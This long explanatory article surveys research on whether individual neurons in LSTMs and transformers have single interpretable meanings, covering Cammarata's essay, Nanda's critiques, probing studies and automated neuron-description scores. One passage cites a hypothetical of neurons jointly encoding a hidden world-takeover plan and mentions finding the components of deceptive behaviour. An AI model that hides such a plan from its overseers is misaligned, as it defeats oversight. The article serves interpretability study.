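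This supports Cammarata's suggestion, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, that researchers should think of neurons as controlling the flow of information instead of as nouns. But a neuron that rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once could still add them on separate occasions, for example one with positive activations and the other with negative ones. The "John" neuron also differs from concept detectors in LSTMs such as the sentiment neuron, whose value tracks a property of the review so far. It has a clear effect on the next word, but the text that activates it has no obvious common property. Researchers looking for neurons like the sentiment neuron would have counted the "John" neuron as a failure.

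### Does every list have something in common?

Cammarata suggests that people often call a neuron polysemantic because they have not yet found a good explanation for it. If someone held this view without exception, no evidence could refute it, because they could always blame a failure on not having looked hard enough. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda objects to Cammarata's loose definition of a single meaning and thinks several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

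Hyperdimensional unintentionally illustrates the danger of accepting a label because it fits the inputs a neuron responds to. Its invented neuron responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. Italy produces all of them, which suggests the label "made in Italy", but the United States also produces the six named here. For the label to be justified, the neuron should also respond to Parmesan and Vespa scooters, and respond less to a German sports car than to an Italian one.

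A rough calculation shows how easily a description can fit by luck. Suppose a neuron responds to four things chosen at random, and a researcher can think of 1,000 descriptions, each of which applies to a random fifth of all things. The chance that a given description fits all four is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 80 per cent. But the chance that a description that fits by luck will also fit five further examples is only about 1 in 3,000.

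The best evidence for a description comes from examples that nobody used to write it, including some where the description implies that the neuron should be inactive. The "pr" neuron does well by this standard, because Cammarata already had the description when he decoded the strings, which could have contained anything. Researchers could also test their own judgement by asking a judge to describe groups of examples, some from a single neuron and others mixed from several, without revealing which are which. If the judge found a common theme as often in the mixed groups as in the real ones, the themes would be weak evidence of what the neurons respond to.

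Some neurons remain hard to describe in one phrase. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, gives three examples from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. One neuron responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. These may be real mixtures, or the topics may be connected in a way that would appear only in what each neuron adds to the output. A model this small should have broad neurons anyway. The third neuron scored 0.93 on an automated interpretability test, higher than the other two, so a high score doesn't establish that a neuron has a single meaning.

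### From single neurons to the whole network

Hindustan Times reports that Nanda is also concerned that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does but will find it hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct descriptions of each neuron would not reveal the plan. The MLP neurons of Llama-3-8B form about 105 billion pairs, so nobody could check every pair individually, let alone larger combinations.

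Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved entry limits what the neighbouring ones can be. He expects understanding one part of a network to help researchers understand others, and he thinks that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that matter for safety. He doubts that researchers can identify the components of deceptive behaviour without looking at the network in detail. He also suggests that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but he labels that idea highly speculative. Nanda is concerned that researchers cannot check their understanding of a network the way a crossword solver can check that every square is full and every crossing agrees.

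One demonstration in the essay links a group of neurons to a model's answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, reports that Qwen3-32B answers a two-step riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Cammarata removed a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" instead, and the probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

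Yavuz accepts that the group matters, but asks how many of its neurons the effect requires and whether they carry information specific to the question. In Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smaller models tested, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city over a wrong one by 27 per cent, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 activations with their values from questions about other capitals also had almost no effect, and the activations hardly varied from question to question. The model depended on these neurons, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carried information about the particular city.

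With riddles like the *Lion King* one, the selected neurons did respond to the content. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the riddle, and Qwen3-1.7B changed its answer from Scar to Simba. Copying just four of the 12 was enough to change the answer. Across three small models, the full group reversed the model's preference in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each reverse it. A label such as "Lion King" may therefore fit a group of neurons without explaining what any one of them contributes. Yavuz did not test the essay's 18 neurons and does not claim to refute its result.

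Many readers were more enthusiastic than the specialists. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember the essay as a major moment in scientific history. Nanda called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Evžen Wybitul, whom thezvi quotes, noticed that much of the excitement came from people at OpenAI outside interpretability, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, said the essay was fine. Cammarata published a follow-up after the online discussion. thezvi considers the work solid but in some ways overstated. Steven Boykey Sidley, a visiting professor at Rhodes University in South Africa, pointed out that the findings had not been peer reviewed.

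### The technical companion

The more detailed companion paper that the essay promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. All five authors, including Cammarata, work at Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Their claim is more careful than the essay's title. They grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and argue that a neuron's important activations have a small set of functions that a short description can capture.

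Tigges and colleagues first tested how much weak activations matter. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations on each pass through the model raised the prediction loss by 2.9 per cent. They found that neurons exert most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of activation or below the 3rd. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, secondary features appeared in the weaker activations, so mixed responses at that level may not make a neuron much harder to interpret.

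However, the removal could have a large effect on rare text while barely changing the average loss. If it added 5 to the loss on one token in 1,000 and changed nothing elsewhere, the average would rise by only 0.005. The result therefore doesn't resolve Nanda's concern, since the behaviours that worry safety researchers are likely to be rare.

The researchers then looked for a way to count a neuron's functions without judging whether the texts that activate it seem related. They traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later neurons use it, and grouped the activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered overwhelmingly more than the others. One neuron, for example, responds to Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. Readers could disagree about whether that is one meaning, since Colorado has tornadoes, but grouping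 by connections doesn't depend on their judgment.

This partly addresses the complaint that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. It also changes the question, because Tigges and colleagues treat similarity between the activating texts as secondary. A neuron can have one mode under their method and still respond to texts a person would call unrelated.

Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in three ways. A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text. For strong activations, values simulated from the description undid 73 per cent of the reversible damage from ablating the neuron. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus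 of 10 billion tokens.

These results address the worry about after-the-fact labels better than the essay's examples do, because a label that merely fits a list of old examples shouldn't help anyone write new text that activates the neuron. But random text is an easy comparison. The description "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded only to sports teams in Denver. A harder test would include passages about Colorado that don't mention sports. The simulation result also covers only strong activations, a limit that Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) keep in their summary of the work in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. Even for strong activations, the descriptions failed to recover about a quarter of the effect.

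## Whether the concepts found in LSTMs have neurons in transformers

The explanations imply different results for a search for the LSTM concepts in a transformer. If superposition and broad training data are responsible, grammatical number should still have its own neurons, but sentiment might not. If architecture is responsible, a transformer should represent the same concepts in the residual stream or at particular tokens. If Cammarata is right, the neurons should exist but may represent something broader or narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. If the LSTM neurons were the best of thousands, an equally thorough search of a transformer should find a few that are just as good.

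### Sentiment

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) looked for sentiment in the residual streams of GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models. The prompts followed the pattern "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with the adjective and verb either both positive or both negative. The researchers recorded the residual stream at the adjective and used five methods to find a direction that separated the positive prompts from the negative ones. The simplest method subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive one. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, any two of the five directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, while a random direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

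To test whether the model uses this direction, they paired prompts of opposite sentiment. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced only the stream's component along the direction with its value from the other prompt. In Pythia-1.4B, doing this with the best direction reversed the model's preference between positive and negative completions on all the test prompts built from the template. It also reversed the preference on 53.5 per cent of 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), all of which the model had classified correctly beforehand, compared with 0.6 per cent for a random direction. But the researchers had found the best direction by optimising for this effect on the template prompts. A direction from an ordinary logistic regression reversed the preference on 86.4 per cent of the template prompts and only 16.8 per cent of the SST pairs.

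Ablation gave a clearer result. When Tigges and colleagues removed the direction at every token and layer in Pythia-2.8B, accuracy fell from 100 to 62 per cent on SST reviews the model had originally classified correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1 per cent. The published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), reports the same findings in Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models.

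The sentiment direction is spread over many coordinates of the residual stream, which is expected because the stream has no privileged basis. Some MLP neuron could still track sentiment. In an appendix, Tigges and colleagues looked for neurons in GPT-2 Small whose output vectors point along the sentiment direction. A few aligned with it far more closely than the rest, and the ones they describe have narrow roles. One activates on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate". Another activates on "but" after "not bad", and a third on words like "however" after something negative. Someone who read the top examples for these neurons would probably label them as phrase detectors and might never connect them with sentiment.

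These examples don't include a measure of how well any one neuron classifies reviews, so they don't rule out a sentiment neuron in GPT-2. They do suggest how a transformer could represent sentiment without one. Many neurons that respond to specific constructions can each add a little to a shared direction, and later layers can read the total. The LSTM also represents sentiment along a single direction, which happens to coincide with one memory cell.

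The two networks also seem to store the information in different places. When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, which express no sentiment, accuracy on the SST reviews fell to 82 per cent, nearly half the drop caused by removing it everywhere. They also gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one person loves parties and another hates them, and asked how one of them felt about an invitation. Swapping the information at the commas after the two descriptions affected the answer about as much as swapping it at the words in the descriptions. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases before them when no irrelevant text followed the descriptions, and 1.15 times the effect when 22 irrelevant tokens did.

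The transformer apparently summarizes the sentiment of a clause at its punctuation, and attention retrieves the summary when it is relevant. Most of the words in between don't have to carry the sentiment, whereas an LSTM has to carry it through every character. This fits the architectural explanation well.

The training data remains a possible explanation, because GPT-2 and Pythia learned from broad collections of text, not only from product reviews.

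### French text and compound words

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched MLP neurons for more than 100 features, though not for sentiment. They studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, or 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers limited to at most k neurons from a layer. To choose those neurons, they started with the ones whose average activation differed most between texts with and without the feature, then repeatedly retrained the classifier and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. If k = 1 works as well as k = 256, a single neuron carries the information the probe needs.

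One neuron was enough to detect some features. Using parliamentary proceedings in nine languages, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that is active on French and mostly inactive on the other languages. They checked its activation token by token to make sure it didn't respond only to French nouns, for example. They found similar neurons for text from the US patent office and for the programming language Go. The Go neuron activates on the word "return" in Go code but not in other languages that use the same keyword. Most such neurons were in the middle layers.

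Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 per cent and hardly affected other languages. Doing the same in the largest model raised the loss by only 0.2 per cent. The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. The similarity between these ratios may be a coincidence, but a larger model has more neurons that can contribute to the same function or compensate when one is set to zero.

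The evidence for the French neuron is stronger than for Karpathy's quotation cell, which nobody ablated. Like the dialect neuron in GPT-2 Small, the French neuron tracks a lasting property of the text. Gurnee and colleagues avoided claiming they had proven the neuron monosemantic. It also responds to French names in text in other languages, and it could have further meanings too rare to detect in their samples.

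Other features had no such neuron. A probe for detecting false factual statements did badly with few neurons and kept improving until it had about 1,024, when it reached 90 per cent accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspected that even this probe detected how unexpected a statement was rather than whether it was false.

Compound words gave the best evidence of superposition. The researchers chose 21 pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. They trained probes to tell each pair from pairs that share only one of its words. Many single neurons in the early layers made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a much wider range of text, each of these neurons also activated on a great many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors", yet 16 of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens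 are on fragments of German words that begin with "Schönhe".

A model can still recognise a phrase by combining such neurons. Suppose three neurons each reach 4 on "social security" and 6 on various other phrases, and no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their sum is 12 on "social security" and at most 6 on anything else. In Pythia-1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that behave much like this, and their sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Phrases can share neurons with little interference here because only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two phrases are never active at once.

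The phrase neurons and the French neuron fit the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which predicts that rare features share neurons while common, important features have dedicated ones. The LSTM studies didn't test for rare phrases, so they can't show that an LSTM would represent "social security" any more cleanly than a transformer does.

However, a concept can need several neurons without being in superposition. A probe for athletes found neurons that respond to particular sports, and an athlete's name usually activates only the neuron for that athlete's sport. The general concept is a union of several specific ones, each with its own interpretable neuron. Similarly, a large model could have separate neurons for complaints about deliveries and praise for actors. A search for a single sentiment neuron would fail in that model, even though every neuron involved was easy to interpret.

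### Quotation marks, brackets and grammatical number

Gurnee and colleagues tested features for being inside certain parts of a LaTeX document, such as a subscript, a numerator or a title, but not for being inside a quotation. LaTeX, the typesetting language of many scientific papers, encloses these parts in braces. The probes had to separate the tokens between the braces from other text, much as Karpathy's cells separated text inside quotations or parentheses from the text around it.

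One neuron detected paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95. F1 combines the share of the neuron's detections that are correct with the share of real titles it detects, and a perfect score is 1. But titles accounted for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest came from section headings, which are also enclosed in braces. The score didn't reflect this because headings are so rare that the random sample of non-title text contained hardly any. It makes sense to interpret the neuron as a detector of both titles and headings. It may respond to their wording rather than the braces, and Karpathy's quotation cell may likewise respond to the wording of quotations rather than the quotation marks.

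Some of Karpathy's other cells have partial counterparts in transformers. He found one that was active inside comments and strings in code. Many of the code neurons in Pythia instead switch off inside comments. This shows that the model distinguishes comments from code, but not that it has a neuron active only in comments. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe neurons in GPT-2 Medium whose activation depends on how far a token is from the start of the text. These neurons resemble Karpathy's line-length cell but don't reset at a line break.

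Their clearest bracket example is a late neuron that lowers the probability of an opening parenthesis as the next token. Neurons of this kind tend to be active when the token they suppress is plausible but not certain, so they seem to adjust a prediction that other neurons have already made. Such a neuron has an interpretable effect on the output but does not record that a bracket is open. Gao's sparse transformer measured bracket depth with attention and one coordinate of the residual stream, so a search of MLP neurons could miss the main mechanism.

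Grammatical number is the closest match between the concepts found in LSTM units and those found in transformer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues automatically labelled text with parts of speech and grammatical properties, and found GPT-2 neurons that respond selectively to plurals, and others for negation and verb forms. But a neuron that is active on the word "boys" has a different function from unit 776 in Lakretz's LSTM, which stores the plural number of the subject until the verb.

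The two number units in Lakretz's LSTM and the 200 or so neurons in Arora's agreement circuit are also hard to compare. Lakretz and colleagues counted only units whose removal did severe damage by itself, whereas Arora and colleagues counted all the neurons needed to reproduce nearly the whole behaviour. Using Arora's criterion, Lakretz and colleagues would also have counted many minor contributors, such as the ten short-range units and unit 1150. The transformer's circuit is a smaller share of its network, at most 0.04 per cent of Llama's MLP neurons, compared with 0.15 per cent of the LSTM's units. A fair comparison would apply one criterion to both, for example by ablating each of Llama's MLP neurons separately on Lakretz's sentences.

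The neuron closest to a grammatical concept may not match it exactly. In Pythia-6.9B, Gurnee and colleagues found one neuron that responds to every passive verb but also to neighbouring prepositions and some participles. Another responds to most verbs but not to passive ones. Neither matches a standard grammatical category, but both have fairly definite roles, roughly as Cammarata would expect.

### The same labels in ELMo and three transformers

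In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) used the same test to compare ELMo, an LSTM model that processes text in both directions, with three early transformers (BERT, XLNet and a transformer version of ELMo). The test used four sets of word labels: parts of speech, semantic categories such as "location" or "event", positions within phrases (chunking), and detailed syntactic roles (CCG tagging).

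For each model and set of labels, Durrani and colleagues trained a linear probe on the outputs of all layers together and ranked the coordinates by their weights. They then trained new probes on the highest-ranked coordinates, adding 1 per cent of the network at a time, until accuracy came within half a percentage point of the original probe's. The table shows how many coordinates this took.

| | ELMo (LSTM) | Transformer ELMo | BERT | XLNet |
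|---|---|---|---|---|
| All coordinates | 3,072 | 7,168 | 9,984 | 9,984 |
| Parts of speech | 368 | 430 | 400 | 400 |
| Semantic categories | 307 | 716 | 400 | 400 |
| Positions within phrases | 983 | 860 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Syntactic roles | 1,014 | 2,365 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Durrani and colleagues concluded that ELMo, an LSTM, generally needed fewer neurons than the other models, and that its transformer version needed more. This is weak evidence that LSTMs concentrate information in fewer neurons. For parts of speech, the differences between models are smaller than the number of neurons the researchers added at each step, which was about 72 for the transformer version of ELMo and 100 for BERT. For positions within phrases, ELMo needed more neurons than its transformer version.

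The large gap for syntactic roles depends on the cut-off. When Durrani and colleagues allowed accuracy to fall by about two percentage points, the LSTM needed 675 coordinates and its transformer version 716. Most of the 2,365 coordinates were therefore needed only for the last point or two of accuracy. The result also reverses when measured as a share of each model's coordinates. For parts of speech, the LSTM needed 12 per cent and its transformer version only 6 per cent, because the LSTM is less than half the size.

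The counts run into the hundreds partly because each probe has to tell dozens of labels apart. The half-point criterion is also strict enough that even the LSTM's sentiment neuron, which fell 0.58 points short of the full set of units on IMDB, would have narrowly failed it. Some labels, such as interjections and the particle "to", needed few coordinates in every model, while plural proper nouns needed many.

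A more basic limitation is that none of these coordinates are neurons in the narrower sense. Durrani and colleagues used the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which belong to the residual stream. ELMo's coordinates aren't memory cells either, because a learned matrix mixes the cells of each LSTM layer into a shorter output vector. There is therefore no strong reason to expect the coordinates to align with concepts in either architecture. The study shows no sign of a large difference between LSTMs and transformers in how widely they spread grammatical information, but it can't show whether memory cells are easier to interpret than MLP neurons.

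The probes may also have learned partly from which words were present. To check, Durrani and colleagues gave every word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it. With the 368 selected ELMo coordinates, accuracy was 96.2 per cent on real parts of speech and about 58 per cent on the arbitrary labels. For syntactic roles in BERT, the figures were 92.4 and about 77 per cent. The selected coordinates did better on this check than the full set, but still contained much information about word identity.

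The transformers BERT and XLNet had the same number and size of layers but different training objectives. XLNet's coordinates tended to be specific to one label, whereas BERT's served several, although both models needed about the same number in total. Training can evidently change how specialised the coordinates are without a change of architecture.

### How many neurons recur when only the random seed changes

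Before treating a missing match between an LSTM and a transformer as evidence, one needs to know how often neurons match between two transformers. Gurnee and colleagues measured this in 2024 with GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They ran five such models on 100 million tokens, took each neuron i in one model, and found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated with it most strongly. From this they subtracted the best correlation with random mixtures of neurons:

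excess(i) = average over the four models of [max corr(i, a neuron) − max corr(i, a random mixture)]

If the layer had no privileged basis, single neurons would match no better than mixtures, and the excess would be about zero. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3 per cent) qualified, compared with about 1.3 per cent in Pythia-160M and 4.2 per cent in GPT-2 Small.

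Many of the universal neurons recognise one word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters have dedicated neurons. Others respond to medical text, to places in Japan or Canada, or to a comma just before the current token. Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that respond to a single feature.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) later repeated the analysis and reported similar numbers. It used 5 million tokens to examine five GPT-2 Small models from the same public collection at three stages of training. The universal share rose from 4.7 per cent at the first stage to 5.7 per cent at the last, and over 80 per cent of the neurons that were universal at one stage remained universal at the next. But the share depends heavily on the threshold. At the last stage, it was 2.4 per cent with a threshold of 0.6 and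 11.3 per cent with 0.4.

Nandan and colleagues also report that setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the non-universal ones changed them very little. The second finding is surprising, because the non-universal neurons make up about 94 per cent of the total, and is worth confirming before anyone relies on it.

Gurnee and colleagues chose models that differ only in the random seed because this is probably the smallest possible change, so that their result would roughly bound what to expect from larger changes. If 95 to 99 per cent of neurons have no close match after such a small change, we shouldn't expect a typical LSTM cell to have one in a transformer either. We can therefore learn very little about architecture from a failed match. Durrani and colleagues mention a comparison by Wu and colleagues (2020) that supports this,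 since it found that different architectures had similar overall representations but different individual neurons.

However, two neurons can detect the same concept and still fail this test. If each has a correlation of 0.7 with French text and the rest of their activity is unrelated, their correlation with each other is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the threshold even before subtracting the baseline. The problem is worse between architectures. An LSTM cell might be on throughout every quotation, while a transformer neuron is on at only one in five of those tokens and never outside a quotation. If quotations make up 2 per cent of the text, the correlation is only about 0.44. The share of concepts that have a neuron in both models could therefore be much higher than the share of neurons that match.

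The neurons reported in the LSTM studies are also not a random sample. Several groups found a sentiment neuron again after retraining on Amazon reviews, which would be very unlikely if each neuron had only a 1 to 5 per cent chance of recurring. Neurons for common and useful concepts seem to recur far more reliably than typical neurons do. For these concepts, a careful search that finds no neuron in a transformer would be informative, provided that the transformer learned from similar text and the researchers tested for the concept directly instead of looking for a matching activation pattern.

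## What share of transformer neurons can be read, and whether size matters

A search that finds a neuron for French or for plurals shows what the most readable neurons in a network are like, but not the typical ones. To estimate what share of a network's neurons people can read, researchers have to apply the same criterion to every neuron or to a random sample. For a single model, GPT-2 XL, published estimates of that share range from 0.2 per cent to about 70 per cent.

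### Guessing activations from a description

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a transformer with about 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 five of the 64-token passages that activated the neuron most, along with its activation at every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and asked for a short description. The news site The Decoder gives the example of a neuron that supposedly responds to references to films, characters and entertainment.

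GPT-4 then tested each description by using it to predict the neuron's activation at each token of ten new passages, without being given the real activations. Five passages activated the neuron strongly and five were random. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The square of the score is the share of the variation in activations that the predictions can account for, so a score of 0.7 means they can account for roughly half of it.

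Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent of the total, scored above 0.7, which is the source of the figure people quoted in 2026. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, at least 1,000 neurons scored 0.8 or more, but most of those weren't very interesting.

A neuron with one meaning can still score low, so the 1.7 per cent is not the share of neurons with one meaning. Suppose a neuron fires on one in four French tokens and on nothing else, and French makes up 10 per cent of the test passages. If GPT-4 has the correct description, "French text", and predicts the same high activation for every French token, the score is only 0.48.

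A neuron with two meanings can score higher if its description covers both. If it fires equally often on French and on computer code, each 5 per cent of the tokens, a description that mentions only French scores 0.69, just under the threshold, while one that mentions both scores 1. The method therefore measures how well a short description predicts activations, however many meanings the description contains.

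The score also depends on who writes the description. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, and that scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples, was shown the neuron's responses to them, and revised its description. GPT-4 had surely described some of the other 98.3 per cent of neurons badly.

Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a non-profit research lab, improved this part of the method in 2024 to describe the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They generated several candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the one that best allowed a second fine-tuned model to predict the neuron's activations. The procedure produces a description even for a neuron with no pattern, so describing every neuron doesn't show that every neuron is readable. They also found that the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's, but this doesn't show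 that every neuron is readable either, since a person and a model can describe a messy neuron equally badly.

### From 1.7 to 90 per cent

In 2026, Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with newer AI tools. Hindustan Times reports that he now thinks about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger and newer model, he put about 90 per cent of neuron poles in the same category. Roughly another 7 per cent had two related functions, and he and his colleagues didn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. The table shows these figures alongside Elhage and colleagues' 2022 ratings of neurons in the ordinary transformers they compared with their SoLU models.

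| Model and year | What was judged | Judge | Criterion | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformers, 2022 | Neurons in a blinded test | People | A clear hypothesis found quickly | 35% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | GPT-4 | Score above 0.7 | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | 500 random neurons | Cammarata, with newer AI tools | One main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | Cammarata, with newer AI tools | One main job | about 90% |

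The two GPT-2 XL rows are the most useful comparison because the model is the same in both. Sampling error can't explain the gap between them, since with 500 neurons it is only about 4 percentage points in either direction. The rise from 1.7 to 70 per cent therefore comes entirely from how people looked at the neurons and what they counted as success. Properties of Qwen3-32B can explain at most the remaining 20 points.

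Better tools and a more lenient criterion both contributed to the rise, and the published figures don't separate their effects. GPT-4 had one attempt to describe each neuron from five passages, while Cammarata could investigate puzzling examples, as he did when he decoded the Base64 strings that activated his "pr" neuron. But the French neuron that scored 0.48 would pass his more lenient test with the same description, because it has one main meaning even if nobody can predict which French tokens activate it. Scoring the new descriptions of the 500 neurons with the 2023 method would show how much of the rise is due to better descriptions.

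The Qwen figure counts poles instead of neurons. GPT-2 XL's nonlinearity never outputs a value below about −0.17, so its neurons have, in effect, only a positive pole. Qwen3-32B's gated neurons each have two usable poles. If 10 per cent of poles fail the test, between 80 and 90 per cent of neurons have two poles that pass, depending on how often both poles of a neuron fail together. Even when both poles pass, they may have different functions. One neuron in the agreement circuit that Arora and colleagues found was negative on English plural subjects and positive on Spanish and Portuguese verb forms. It could count as two successes when poles are counted, even though someone looking for a single meaning would probably not find one.

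thezvi also warns that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent isn't a like-for-like comparison. It combines a different model, a different unit, a different judge and a different idea of what it means to have read a neuron. The 70 per cent figure is better evidence that the early count was too pessimistic, though it still depends on Cammarata's judgement.

### What counts as one meaning

Cammarata's 90 per cent includes neurons with small related offshoots, which he reports are common. He recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings". Whether a neuron falls in the 90 per cent or the 7 per cent therefore depends on how large a second meaning must be to count as a separate function. HeadTopics notes that the Qwen figures also depend on thresholds.

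Nanda considers Cammarata's definition too loose, according to IBTimes UK. Under that definition, the neuron that responds to "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" has one main meaning that grew. A strict definition would give it at least two meanings, because nothing about the letters "iy" would lead anyone to expect a response to the full phrase.

Liu and colleagues divide a neuron's description more finely. Their method, *NeuronScope*, splits it into single conditions that a test could falsify, then groups similar conditions into clusters. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a version without the final refinement step produced an average of 5.05 clusters per neuron. One example neuron has separate clusters for causation and for the use of prepositions. Someone else might combine those, since English often expresses causes with prepositions, as in "died from" or "through negligence".

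The same neuron can accurately be described as having five clusters or one main job, because both numbers depend on the method of counting. Counting clusters gives a rare meaning the same weight as a common one, while naming a main job ignores rare meanings almost by definition. The number of clusters also depends on how similar two conditions must be for the algorithm to join them.

The essay anticipates part of Nanda's objection. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, Cammarata calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and would rather ask what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out. This explains why he isn't worried about offshoots, but it makes the 90 per cent figure harder to interpret, since it counts neurons with one main job. The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues comes closer to an answer because its count of modes doesn't depend on whether two topics seem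 related.

How much the definition matters depends on what the count is for. If it is meant to test whether networks pack unrelated concepts together, a neuron with three closely related meanings is evidence against superposition, and Cammarata can reasonably call it a success. Its minor meanings matter as much as its main one, however, if the aim is to predict everything the neuron might do. An explanation that uses 200 poles of typical quality would include about 20 that have no single main function. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles, so the 2 to 4 per cent that remain unexplained are roughly 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

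So Nanda's objection holds if the 90 per cent is meant as a count of monosemantic neurons in the sense the field had been using. It is weaker against the claim that the meanings within a neuron are usually related. A blinded test would do more to settle that claim than a different definition would.

### The same neuron in another dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated a given BERT neuron in each of four datasets, including Wikipedia and a collection of books. They then asked people to find a pattern in each dataset's top sentences. The annotators often found a convincing one, but the same neuron's top sentences from another dataset often had a different pattern that was just as convincing. Someone who had used only one dataset would have given the neuron a simple label and had no reason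 to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, each of which contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. BERT also represents similar sentences by similar vectors, so the sentences in a dataset that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another, whether or not the direction has a general meaning. They found the same effect for combinations of neurons. Some directions, however, kept their meaning across datasets.

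The neurons in this study were coordinates of the vectors that BERT's layers output, which have no privileged basis, so MLP neurons might be less prone to the illusion. A defender of Cammarata's view could also argue that the two patterns are parts of a broader concept that neither dataset shows in full. If so, a description of that concept should predict the neuron's top sentences in a third dataset, which is easy to check.

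The result also makes the LSTM neurons seem a little less special. Karpathy's networks and the review model were each trained on one kind of text, and researchers interpreted their neurons on that same kind of text, so a neuron only had to be consistent within it. In a model trained on the web, a neuron has to be consistent across code, recipes, court judgments and dozens of languages to count as monosemantic. If someone ran GPT-2 XL on film reviews alone, more of its neurons would probably seem to have one meaning.

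### Good scores from untrained networks

Automated scoring has a different weakness, in that features from models with random weights can score about as well as features from trained models. Heap and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) found this in many settings when they trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of many sizes and on copies of them with random weights. A language model described each autoencoder feature, and they tested how well the descriptions picked out the text that activates it.

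A random network hasn't learned anything, but its activations still depend on the text. It turns the same word into a similar vector each time the word occurs, so an SAE can find a feature that responds to the word "Tuesday". The description "the word Tuesday" is correct and earns a high score, but the score measures a regularity in the text that the network has passed along. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text itself may contain many overlapping sparse features, and that a random network largely preserves them. They also found features in the trained models that clearly came from learned computation, but the average score didn't reveal the difference.

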